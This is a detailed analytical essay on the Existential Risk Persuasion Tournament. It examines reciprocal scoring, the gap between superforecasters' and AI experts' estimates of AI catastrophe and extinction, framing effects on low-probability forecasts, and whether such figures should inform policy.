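In June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people for an experiment through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants made forecasts for 30 June, less than four weeks away, on ten subjects, including Covid cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each subject, they gave a median and four other points in the range of possible values. The researchers removed 195 people who had failed attention checks, rushed or given impossible answers, and analysed the remaining 1,284.

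Everyone received $5, and five people in each group could win $100. The researchers told one group of 423 that the prizes would go to the forecasts closest to what happened, and another group of 428 that they would go to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. They drew the winners at random in a control group of 433. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions for comparison.

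The main measure used only the median forecasts and was expressed in standard deviations of the control group's scores, with lower scores being better. The typical score was −0.53 for the group that the researchers paid for accuracy, −0.52 for the reciprocal-scoring group and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the two paid groups could easily be chance (p = 0.40), but the reciprocal group's lead over the control group was unlikely to be (p = 0.001). The superforecasters had the best score, −0.87. People also seem to have worked as hard under reciprocal scoring as under ordinary scoring. They typically spent 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 41 in the accuracy group and 37 in the control group.

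The result was less favourable when the researchers scored all five points of each forecast. The accuracy group scored −0.61 and the reciprocal group −0.51, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The researchers' claim that the two methods are equally accurate therefore holds for people's best guesses, but not quite for their sense of how uncertain those guesses were. This second result is less reassuring for forecasts of extinction, which concern unlikely outcomes.

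The experiment also tested reciprocal scoring under easy conditions. Each question came with a link to past data, so people who looked at it would tend to reach similar answers. The reciprocal group read in the instructions that superforecasters were known to be very accurate and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, so they did not have to work this out for themselves. Nobody could truthfully have told them that superforecasters' estimates for 2100 were known to be very accurate.

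The researchers had tried the method on harder questions in August 2020. They recruited two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters and asked how many Americans would die of Covid in 2020 and 2021. They then asked how the toll would change if the government immediately adopted each of eleven policies, such as a mask mandate, or either of two packages of these policies. The policy questions can never be resolved, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had adopted each policy then. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

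Although the teams could not communicate, they ranked the policies in a similar order by how many lives each would save in 2020. The correlation between their rankings was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Both teams expected a package of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives. Karger and colleagues found some support for the combined ranking in later research, including for its low placement of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. The later evidence for stay-at-home orders was weaker than the forecasters had expected, though many real orders were looser than the one in the question.

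The two teams' forecasts were close to each other, but both were far too low. Their median forecast for American COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, and a typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. Nearly 317,000 people had died that year by 29 September. One bad year doesn't discredit the method, and the forecasters may still have ranked the policies well. But they were some of the best forecasters available, and they were predicting no more than 17 months ahead.

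An anonymous survey afterwards asked whether people had tried to game the system. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they had sometimes reported something else. Those seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average, which is small compared with the gap between superforecasters and experts on AI. Seven people also gave as a reason that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate". The theory is supposed to rule out this shared guess, though the guess seems to have had a limited effect on the numbers.

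In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues wrote that relying on reciprocal scores would require evidence that the scores reduce noise or bias, or that they predict real outcomes. The 2021 experiment provides some of this evidence for outcomes a few weeks away. Hadshar says nobody knows whether forecasters who do well at reciprocal scoring are also more accurate over decades.

### Prizes for persuasive arguments

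FRI offered separate prizes for rationales, the written explanations behind forecasts. Hadshar writes that the tournament was meant to encourage arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, as Karger and colleagues had proposed. For questions about 2024, organisers can check whether a rationale did this once the outcomes are known.

Rewarding arguments by how much they improve other people's accuracy fails for 2100 for the same reasons as the Brier score. Suppose an expert's argument moves a superforecaster from 0.4% to 3% on AI extinction. If humanity survives, the superforecaster's Brier score worsens by less than 0.001, so the expert is barely penalised, and if humanity does not survive, nobody can give the expert credit. A prize for such an argument has to depend on something the organisers can observe at the time, such as how many people it persuaded or how highly a judge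 rates it. In the 2021 paper, the researchers had suggested that outside judges could mark explanations for creativity, logic and factual accuracy, partly to discourage laziness.

The choice of what to reward matters because an argument can persuade people without being right. Alexander describes the XPT's prizes as rewards for good arguments that persuaded others, and Karger and colleagues' 2025 article mentions incentives for participants to share their best arguments. Rewarding persuasion alone would favour confident writers, although the merged teams also included people who disagreed with them and had the same incentive to respond.

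The incentives were also lopsided. A participant could win a prize for persuading a teammate about a forecast for 2100, but the teammate got no direct reward for accepting a good argument and no penalty for ignoring it. Reciprocal scoring gave the teammate a reason to understand what the other group believed, but not to agree with it.

### Do the incentives explain the low numbers?

When FRI published the results, some of Alexander's readers suspected that the payments had pushed the estimates down. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting the end of the world, and superforecasters are used to competing for prizes. Alexander considered and rejected this explanation on Astral Codex Ten, where he also considered whether experts had been protecting their reputations.

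He pointed out that most of the money was for other things: persuading people, predicting nearer events such as a small pandemic, and guessing what others would say. He also thought the tournament mostly consisted of asking people with good track records for their honest impressions, and that at some point one has to trust them to give these. He argued that the probabilities were too low for anyone to bother adjusting them for money, since everyone involved was clever enough to see that survival to 2100 would hardly distinguish a forecast of 0.4% from one of 3%.

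This convincingly answers the charge that money biased the forecasts for 2100, but it does not show that money improved them. If forecasters had no financial reason to shade an answer from 3% to 0.4%, they also had none to spend another ten hours finding out which figure was closer to the truth. Alexander also relied on past experiments as validation of reciprocal scoring, but their clearest support for it comes from questions about the following month.

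Both groups also worked under the same rules, so a general pull towards zero would have lowered the experts' forecasts too. It could explain the gap between the groups only if superforecasters responded to it more strongly. They might have, after years of contests in which dramatic events usually didn't happen, but they would have brought that habit with them, and FRI could not have removed it by paying people differently.

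The forecasts of AI catastrophe provide a partial test of whether superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction risk because nobody could collect a reward after extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most people alive, probably including someone to score the forecasts. If the lack of a reward explained the low estimates, superforecasters should have been much closer to the experts on catastrophe, but their estimates were still several times lower.

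## The median estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100

The superforecasters' median was lower than the AI experts' for every AI outcome and every date, by a factor ranging from about six to 200. According to Hadshar, participants estimated how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, or to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by each of three dates: 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also estimated the probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, by the same dates. The estimates are cumulative, so a forecast for 2100 includes everything that might happen before then.

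Both thresholds are extreme. Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but took a few decades to do so. Recorded history may contain no catastrophe as the tournament defines it.

Eighty-eight superforecasters answered both questions. Thirty AI experts answered the question about catastrophe, and 29 answered the one about extinction. The final medians were as follows.

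| Outcome | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.34 |
| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 | 4.27 |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.87 |
| AI extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.07 |
| AI extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.62 |

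The figures are less exact than they look. With 88 forecasts, the median is the midpoint between the 44th and the 45th, so the last digits of 0.38% and 2.13% depend on two people's answers. Hadshar also rounds loosely in her commentary, putting the experts' 2100 medians at around four times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and around ten times for extinction. The correct multiples are 5.6 and 7.9.

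### How the gap changes with the date

The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 was one in a million, and the experts' was one in 5,000. The experts' median was 200 times higher, but the gap was only 0.02 percentage points because both groups thought extinction very unlikely. For 2100, the medians were about one in 263 for superforecasters and one in 33 for experts, so the ratio fell to about eight while the gap grew to 2.62 percentage points.

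Part of the disagreement seems to be about timing. Subtracting the 2050 medians from the 2100 medians puts more than 90% of the superforecasters' extinction risk after 2050, compared with about 63% of the experts'. These shares are rough, because the median forecaster for one date may not be the median forecaster for another. The superforecasters' estimates were far below the experts' for 2030 and proportionally closer for 2100, as they would be if superforecasters simply expected dangerous AI to arrive later. But a gap remained in 2100, so superforecasters either expected a very long delay or also thought advanced AI would be less dangerous once it arrived.

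Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that whether to compare forecasts by ratio or by percentage points depends on how someone plans to use them. An economist calculating expected harm multiplies the probability of an event by the harm it would cause, so an eightfold difference in probability becomes an eightfold difference in expected harm. With eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 240 million lives, and a 0.38% chance means about 30 million. Forecasts of 50% and 60% are further apart in percentage points, but their expected losses differ by only a fifth.

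Percentage points matter more to someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed limit. Karger gives the example of a 5% limit on the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100. The superforecasters' median of about 2% is already below that limit, whereas the experts' 12% would have to fall by more than half.

### From catastrophe to extinction

The groups also seem to differ over how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill everyone. For 2100, the superforecasters' median for extinction is 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' is 25%. For 2030, the shares are 1% and about 6%. A plausible reading is that both groups thought AI in the 2020s might contribute to a disaster but was very unlikely to be able to cause extinction, and that they were less sure of this for AI in later decades.

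These percentages are ratios of medians, which can be very different from the typical person's ratio. Suppose three people forecast catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and extinction at 1%, 0.02% and 0.1%, in the same order. The first thinks any catastrophe would end in extinction, and the other two think only one in a hundred would, so the typical ratio is 1%. But the median for catastrophe is 2% and the median for extinction is 0.1%, which gives a ratio of 5%. So the 18% does not mean that a typical superforecaster thought an AI catastrophe had an 18% chance of causing extinction.

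### AI compared with other dangers

FRI asked about other causes of catastrophe and extinction too. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 were:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 8.6% |
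| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The pathogen row is less comparable than the others. FRI's funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so FRI asked about these risks in a one-off survey after the tournament instead of during the debates. Each pathogen figure is the sum of two medians, one for engineered pathogens and one for natural ones.

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A nuclear war could kill a billion people and still leave billions alive, and the superforecasters apparently thought few nuclear catastrophes would lead to extinction.

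For 2030, the superforecasters considered nuclear weapons a greater risk than AI for both catastrophe and extinction. Their median for nuclear catastrophe was 0.5%, 50 times their median for AI, and their median for nuclear extinction was 0.001%, ten times their median for AI. For 2050, their median for AI was higher than for nuclear weapons on extinction (0.03% against 0.01%) but lower on catastrophe (0.73% against 1.83%). Hadshar describes their estimates of extinction risk from AI by 2050 and 2100 as roughly an order of magnitude larger than those for nuclear weapons, but the medians are only three and five times as large.

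Hadshar also says that the superforecasters gave much lower numbers than Toby Ord but agreed with him about the ratios between the risks. This is roughly true of nuclear weapons and natural causes, but not of AI or engineered pathogens. Ord put existential catastrophe from AI at 10% and from nuclear war at 0.1%, a hundredfold difference. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were 7.4 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, whereas Ord rated engineered pathogens about 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war. The superforecasters therefore do not seem to have scaled down the best-known published estimates.

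According to the announcement, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. As a ratio, though, the gap on nuclear extinction is almost as wide as the gap on AI. The nuclear experts' median of 0.55% is 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. AI experts were therefore not unusually alarmed for specialists. Specialists in both fields may have known something the superforecasters didn't, or people who already worry about a danger may be more likely to study it.

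The two groups did agree about non-human causes of extinction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that experts put the chance of extinction from these causes by 2100 at about 0.004%, virtually the same as the superforecasters. Before the tournament, he had thought that experts might give higher figures for everything because they were worse at judging small probabilities. The agreement counts against this explanation. He suggests that the groups agreed because the record of past asteroid impacts gives forecasters a base rate to start from. No such record exists for AI or full-scale nuclear war.

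For all causes combined, the experts' median estimates were a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 9% and 1%. The extinction figures may be unreliable, because Karger gives 6% and 1% as the forecasts for AI alone later in the same interview.

FRI asked about total risk separately, so readers can check whether the answers are consistent. The superforecasters' four extinction medians for 2100 add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% for all causes. For 2050, the medians for AI, nuclear weapons and non-human causes add up to about 0.04%, while the median for all causes is 0.3%, roughly seven times as high. The 2050 sum leaves out pathogens, but their extinction median is only 0.012% for the whole period to 2100, so they could not explain much of the difference.

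The medians for individual dangers do not have to add up to the median for total risk. If three people each give a different danger 1% and the other two zero, the median for every danger is zero, but the median total is 1%. According to the announcement, however, forecasts were highly correlated across topics, so people who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about pathogens and nuclear weapons. When the same people give the highest estimates for every danger, the medians come much closer to adding up. The superforecasters may have included other causes in their totals, even ones nobody has thought of yet. They may also have given inconsistent answers because probabilities this small mean little to most people.

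### How widely each group was spread

The medians don't show how enormously the forecasts vary within each group. In the individual forecasts FRI published, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. At least a tenth of the superforecasters put the probability below 0.00002%, or one in five million.

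Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between about 0.1% and near certainty on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by the same amount. The midpoint between 0.1% and 100% on that scale is 3.2%, so an even spread would produce a median close to the experts' 3%. Most of the experts did not put the risk near 3% themselves.

The superforecasters' average forecast for 2030 depends heavily on whether it is a mean or a median. In the first stage, one superforecaster gave a 21.9% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030. FRI's charts omit this forecast because they stop just above the 95th percentile of participants. If the other 87 had all answered zero, the mean would still have been about 0.25%, or 2,500 times the final median of 0.0001%. FRI gives the standard deviation of the superforecasters' 2030 forecasts as 2.6 percentage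 points, and that one answer among 87 zeros would alone produce a standard deviation of 2.3.

At every stage, at least one superforecaster gave AI extinction by 2030 a probability of exactly zero. Taken literally, this means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, since zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. That is a strange claim for a skilled forecaster, though some may have just rounded down. The zeros do not distort the median, but they rule out the geometric mean, since a single zero makes that average zero. The geometric mean would otherwise suit estimates of very different sizes.

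Relative disagreement was greatest about the nearest date. The AI experts' highest forecast of extinction by 2030 was about ten billion times their lowest. The middle half of the superforecasters' forecasts also differed by a larger factor for 2030 than for 2100. The 15 general experts on existential risk disagreed widely about 2030 too, although their forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 mostly lay within one or two orders of magnitude of each other.

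This may be because someone who is sure that an event won't happen soon has little basis for choosing between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. If so, the 200-fold gap between the groups for 2030 is the least trustworthy ratio in the tournament's AI results, because many people may have picked their numbers almost arbitrarily.

### What the confidence intervals cover

Despite this spread, the Forecasting Research Institute's confidence intervals for the medians are narrow. For total extinction risk by 2100, the top of the 95% interval was about twice the bottom for superforecasters, three times for the experts as a whole, and five times for the general experts on existential risk. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed this out and found it surprising, given how uncertain the subject is.

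Another reader explained that the intervals describe uncertainty about the group's median, not how uncertain each forecaster was. A standard way to calculate such an interval uses only the ranking of the forecasts. Counting from the lowest, the interval runs from roughly the 35th forecast to the 54th for 88 people, and from roughly the 9th to the 21st for 29 people. The 34 lowest forecasts among the superforecasters could have been one in a trillion, and the 34 highest could have been 90%, without moving either end. People also tend to choose round numbers such as 1%, so many forecasts near the middle are likely to be identical, which narrows the interval further.

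The intervals still help in judging whether the gap between the groups is due to chance. The superforecasters' median for total extinction risk was 1%, so an interval around it whose top is twice its bottom cannot extend above 2%. The experts' median was 6%, so an interval around it whose top is three times its bottom cannot extend below 2%. The two intervals can at most touch at 2%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

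This calculation assumes that each group was a random sample from a larger population. The experts were volunteers, and about half of them dropped out, so the intervals leave out what may be the largest source of error in using their median to represent experts in general. The intervals also don't indicate whether either group was right.

### Asking for odds instead of percentages

FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public, whose answers at first looked similar to the experts'. Their median estimate for human extinction caused by AI was 0.001% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Their median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%.

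FRI changed the question format in a follow-up survey of the same sample. It first showed people ten examples of probabilities, including a one-in-two chance that a coin lands tails, a one-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a one-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. It then asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X" for each risk. The median for extinction from any cause by 2100 fell from 5% to one in 15 million, a 750,000-fold drop, and the median for AI extinction fell from 2% to one in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop.

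People who thought extinction from AI had a 2% chance should have answered one in 50. The most likely reason they didn't is that many had no number in mind, only a feeling that extinction was possible but very unlikely. An answer of 1% or 2% seems a natural way to express that feeling on a percentage scale, but one in 50 looks alarmingly high beside the odds of being struck by lightning or becoming president.

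Since the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed two things at once, its survey cannot show whether the odds format or the examples made the difference. One reader of FRI's announcement blamed the format, because people usually see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins and percentages for ordinary ones such as elections. Another suspected the examples and proposed an experiment to separate the two effects. One group would see the original rare events written as percentages, with death by lightning at 0.0003%. The other would see common events written as odds, such as a one-in-six chance of rolling a five and a one-in-100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident. If the examples mattered more, the first group would give lower estimates. It is plausible that people used the examples as a guide, because the public's estimate of one in 30 million is fairly close to the example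 of one in 10 million for a future president.

Estimates can vary almost as much when the wording stays the same. *public opinion about existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two surveys by a researcher named Greenberg, each of more than 200 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Both surveys asked the same question about extinction, but the median was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other, a 100,000-fold difference. Greenberg had people choose from a list of 18 answers, six of them below 1%. In a 2015 study by Randle and Eckersley, the lowest available answer was 1%, labeled "No chance, almost no chance", so anyone who believed the risk was one in a million had to overstate it.

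The finding raises doubts about the tournament's estimates because FRI asked its forecasters for percentages. An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity under the announcement, said the team had thought a lot about framing effects but not much about this one, and that its size had surprised them. The employee believed it had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most experts already had considered views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

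The medians offer some support for this. At least half of the superforecasters gave AI extinction by 2030 a probability of 0.0001% or less, so they were willing to use percentages far below 1%. Both groups also gave very small figures for asteroids and other natural causes. But the public's median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, and the same sample gave wildly inconsistent answers about 2100, so being willing to give a very small percentage evidently does not prevent the effect.

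The reader who had blamed the odds format agreed that forecasters would be less affected, but replied that even a much smaller effect than six orders of magnitude could matter. In the reader's hypothetical example, the switch to odds might lower superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four. The median estimates for AI extinction by 2100 would then be nearly the same, at 0.00038% for superforecasters and 0.0003% for experts. Such a large effect on practised forecasters seems unlikely. However, the FRI employee's reply was based on what sort of people took part, and measuring the effect on them would require asking similar forecasters for odds.

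The same employee said that researchers had studied forecasts of low probabilities very little and that FRI was working on a project to study them. In September 2024, Karger still described this to Rodriguez and Harris as research that FRI wanted to do, and he hoped to have better answers in a year or two. He said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's numbers might be too high or too low.

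He also explained why the subject is hard to study. If researchers ask about many events that each have a one-in-a-billion chance, almost certainly none of them will happen. With 1,000 such questions, researchers could catch someone who answered 1% every time, because those forecasts imply that about ten of the events would happen. They would need millions of questions to distinguish someone who answered one in a million from someone who answered one in a billion.

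### Whether to use the numbers in policy

These weaknesses became more important in September 2026. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had drawn wide attention to the debate among leading AI researchers about the probability of human extinction, often called "p(doom)". Many of their estimates of AI catastrophe were 10%, 20% or higher.

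The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have reissued a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, because they think p(doom) is driving public debate and policymakers' attention more than ever. In a new preface, they write that the latest estimates are no more rigorous than those from 2024, and that p(doom) serves mainly to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification".

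Their argument is partly about political legitimacy. They hold that a government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it stops companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, for example, it has to explain why to the people who would have benefited. Citing a forecast of 3% counts as an explanation only if the forecasters can justify the number. If they themselves announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, they say, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence.

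Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic, one of which is to use past cases. Car insurers use records of similar drivers. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which records they choose, but that is good enough for setting prices. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps answer the central questions of whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

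The second way is to deduce the probability from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because their orbits and impacts obey known physical laws, and there are past impacts to learn from. Nobody has a comparable theory of how societies will develop AI and respond to it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, which a sceptic has no particular reason to share.

The tournament's results fit this analysis fairly well. Experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same estimates for asteroids and other natural causes, where they had data and theory, but very different ones for AI, where they had to rely much more on judgement.

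Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the numbers are still worth publishing because people who make decisions about AI already rely on unstated forecasts. When members of Congress hold a hearing on the dangers of AI, they assume the risk is large enough to deserve their time, but they rarely say how large they think it is. Published estimates give them a starting point for discussion, since a critic can say that the superforecasters missed an important argument or that the experts were too worried. He compares the estimates with surveys in which professional forecasters have regularly given their expectations for inflation and economic growth since the 1960s.

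The comparison with inflation supports only part of his case. Repeated surveys about extinction could usefully show how opinion changes as AI improves. But inflation forecasters find out within a year or so how wrong they were, so people who use their forecasts can take that record into account, which no one can do for forecasts of extinction.

The two sides disagree less than the essay's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to researchers or companies forecasting existential risk. Narayanan advises another FRI project, a panel of AI experts who make regular forecasts, and considers the project extremely valuable. Karger does not claim that either of the tournament's medians is right, and he warns against assuming that the truth lies between them. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they did not think the risks were real, and some of the most worried experts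 may have been too busy working on the dangers to join, so the tournament may have missed people at both extremes.

Karger recommends using the medians to test decisions. If a policy looks worthwhile at both 0.38% and 3%, it doesn't matter which group was right. If it looks worthwhile only at 3%, the policymaker should be less confident about it. This is a sensible use of the figures, and it doesn't require either of them to be accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies much more strongly to presenting one number as a finding.

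But the test works only if the two medians cover most of the plausible range, and the survey of the public gives reason to doubt that. The expected loss from AI extinction by 2100 is about 30 million lives at 0.38%, which would justify very expensive precautions, but only about 270 at the public's estimate of one in 30 million. Few people who have studied the subject would defend the lower estimate, but FRI obtained it from the same respondents who had earlier estimated 2%. A policymaker should therefore treat the eightfold gap between superforecasters and experts as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

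## What the best predictors of other people's forecasts believed

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) cannot yet score the forecasts for 2100, but it used reciprocal scoring to measure how well participants predicted each other's forecasts, which it calls "intersubjective accuracy". According to Hadshar, superforecasters scored higher than experts, and within each group the people with higher scores tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. When FRI announced the results, it said that the best predictors of other people's views gave lower estimates of the risk from every source, not only AI.

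### The top fifth of each group

Hadshar gives separate medians for the top fifth of reciprocal scorers, who were 16 superforecasters and only five AI experts.

| Outcome | By | Top-fifth superforecasters | All superforecasters | Top-fifth AI experts | All AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 0.46% | 0.73% | 0.5% | 5% |
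| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 1.82% | 2.13% | 3% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction | 2050 | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.08% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction | 2100 | 0.088% | 0.38% | 0.24% | 3% |

The five experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole and 0.38% for superforecasters. Using 0.24% instead of 3% lowers the expected loss from 240 million lives to about 19 million. A policymaker who trusted these five people over the other experts could reach quite different conclusions about how much to spend on prevention.

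The top superforecasters differed less from their own group, especially on catastrophe. Their median for catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82%, compared with 2.13% for all superforecasters, but their median for extinction was less than a quarter of the group's. They seem to have been about as worried as other superforecasters that AI would kill a tenth of humanity, but much less worried that it would kill everyone. Their median for extinction was about 5% of their median for catastrophe, compared with 18% for all superforecasters, 8% for the top experts and 25% for all AI experts. These are ratios of medians, so they only roughly indicate what any one person thought.

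The high scorers in the two groups were also closer together on most questions than the full groups were. The gap on extinction by 2100 shrank from about eightfold to less than threefold, and the gap on catastrophe by 2050 nearly vanished. But on extinction by 2050, the top experts' median was 40 times the top superforecasters', slightly more than the 37-fold gap between the full groups. If the medians are a fair guide, the high scorers still disagreed about timing, with the top superforecasters placing almost 98% of the century's extinction risk after 2050, compared with about two-thirds for the top experts.

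### The case for giving high scorers more weight

FRI considers the possibility that forecasts from people who predict others well deserve more weight, because those people may also be more accurate about the world. In the XPT, their forecasts were lower than other people's. Hadshar calls the link to accuracy "plausible" but unproven for long-range forecasts, and leaves readers to decide what to make of the finding.

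It is reasonable to expect some link, because knowing why AI experts are worried helps a forecaster predict that they will answer 3%. A superforecaster who knows the experts' reasons and still answers 0.1% has probably considered the case for a higher risk, while one who expects everybody to answer 0.1% may never have heard it. If so, the top scorers gave low forecasts for extinction because they disagreed with the experts' arguments, not because they were unaware of them.

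Research on shorter-range forecasting offers some support for using reciprocal scores to identify accurate forecasters. Karger and colleagues wrote in their 2022 report that reciprocal scores and ordinary accuracy scores were highly correlated, "at least in the short run". Their 2021 experiment does not settle the question, because a payment scheme can make forecasts more accurate without being a good way to pick out the most accurate individuals.

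In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) collected more than 40 possible signs of forecasting skill from over 20 manuscripts and sorted them into five categories, roughly in order of how strongly each was related to skill. Past accuracy came first and intersubjective measures second, ahead of behaviour on a forecasting platform, psychological test results, and expertise. This ordering seems to favour the XPT's high scorers, and it offers little support for trusting the experts because of their qualifications.

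But the intersubjective measures in that ranking compare a person's own forecast with the crowd's, so a forecaster does well by being close to the consensus. The XPT instead asked people for a separate prediction of what their peers would say, a type of method that Atanasov and Himmelstein left out. The difference matters because the top superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, 0.088%, was well below the medians of both full groups. A measure that rewards closeness to the consensus would give no reason to prefer that figure to the 0.38% median for all superforecasters.

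The XPT has since provided an indirect test of whether high reciprocal scorers are more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, after 38 questions had resolved, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. If high reciprocal scorers are more accurate and also give lower risks, one might expect the participants who were most accurate on short-range questions to have given lower risks too.

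This result weakens the inference but does not refute it, because two things that each correlate with a third need not correlate with each other. Suppose that reciprocal scores had a correlation of 0.5 with short-run accuracy and also of 0.5 with giving low risk estimates. The correlation between short-run accuracy and low estimates could then be anything from −0.5 to 1. It would be 0.25 if reciprocal scores accounted for the whole connection, and a correlation of that size would be hard to detect with only 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events that did not happen. Comparing participants' reciprocal scores with their accuracy on those 38 questions would be a more direct check, which could be repeated when the next questions resolve in 2030.

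Some well-regarded forecasters outside the tournament gave higher estimates. In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter disputed that good forecasters think the risk is low, citing Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record on relevant questions. A reader of FRI's announcement added Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Hadshar lists the Metaculus estimate for AI catastrophe by 2100 as 3.99%, more than double the figure for the top-scoring superforecasters. The reader admitted that these were a handful of examples noticed by someone already worried about AI, but they show that a good forecasting record does not always go with a low estimate.

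### Where the superforecasters' advantage came from

The superforecasters' lead over the experts is weaker evidence than it appears. Hadshar reports that the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts, and that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. She suggests that familiarity could explain this, since superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other and may have known how their colleagues would answer.

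FRI's experts were not a community in the way the superforecasters were, so they did not have the same advantage in predicting each other. They came from several fields, and even the AI experts disagreed widely. An AI researcher who knew many colleagues would still have had trouble guessing the median of the particular people FRI had recruited. It is therefore less impressive that the superforecasters predicted the experts' forecasts as well as the experts did.

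The experts were also an unusual target for reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues had designed for proven forecasters predicting each other. FRI had not chosen the experts for their forecasting records, so predicting their median well showed an understanding of experts, but not necessarily of AI.

Familiarity with superforecasters is a smaller problem for comparisons within each group, but still a problem. Some experts may have spent years on forecasting sites or among people who use them. That would have made superforecasters easier for them to predict, and they may also have picked up the superforecasters' habit of giving low probabilities to dramatic events. Their background would then explain both their high scores and their low forecasts, even if they had no special insight into the risk.

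### How the scoring rule could favour low forecasts

People often assume that others think as they do. Depending on how FRI scored predictions of other people's forecasts, this habit alone could have given better scores to people whose own forecasts were low.

Two hypothetical forecasters know nothing about the other participants and assume that everyone agrees with them. One puts the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the other at 10%. Each enters their own figure as the prediction for both groups, whose final medians were 0.38% and 3%. If the scoring rule adds up squared errors in percentage points, the first forecaster's total is 0.09 + 8.48, or about 8.6, and the second's is 92.5 + 49, or about 142. The less worried forecaster scores much better, although neither has shown any understanding of other people.

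A rule that compared ratios would give a different result. The first forecaster's predictions were too low by factors of 4 and 34, and the second's were too high by factors of 26 and 3. The squared logarithms of those factors add up to about 2.8 for the first forecaster and 2.3 for the second, so the second, more worried forecaster would score slightly better.

This explanation can't be confirmed or ruled out without FRI's scoring formula. If FRI scored errors in squared percentage points, the formula itself could account for some of the link between high scores and low risk forecasts. If it used something closer to ratios, the top superforecasters could not have done well on this question by assuming that others shared their views, since 0.088% is a poor guess for either group. They would have had to know that most people were more worried than they were, which would make their low forecasts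 more impressive.

### What five experts can tell us

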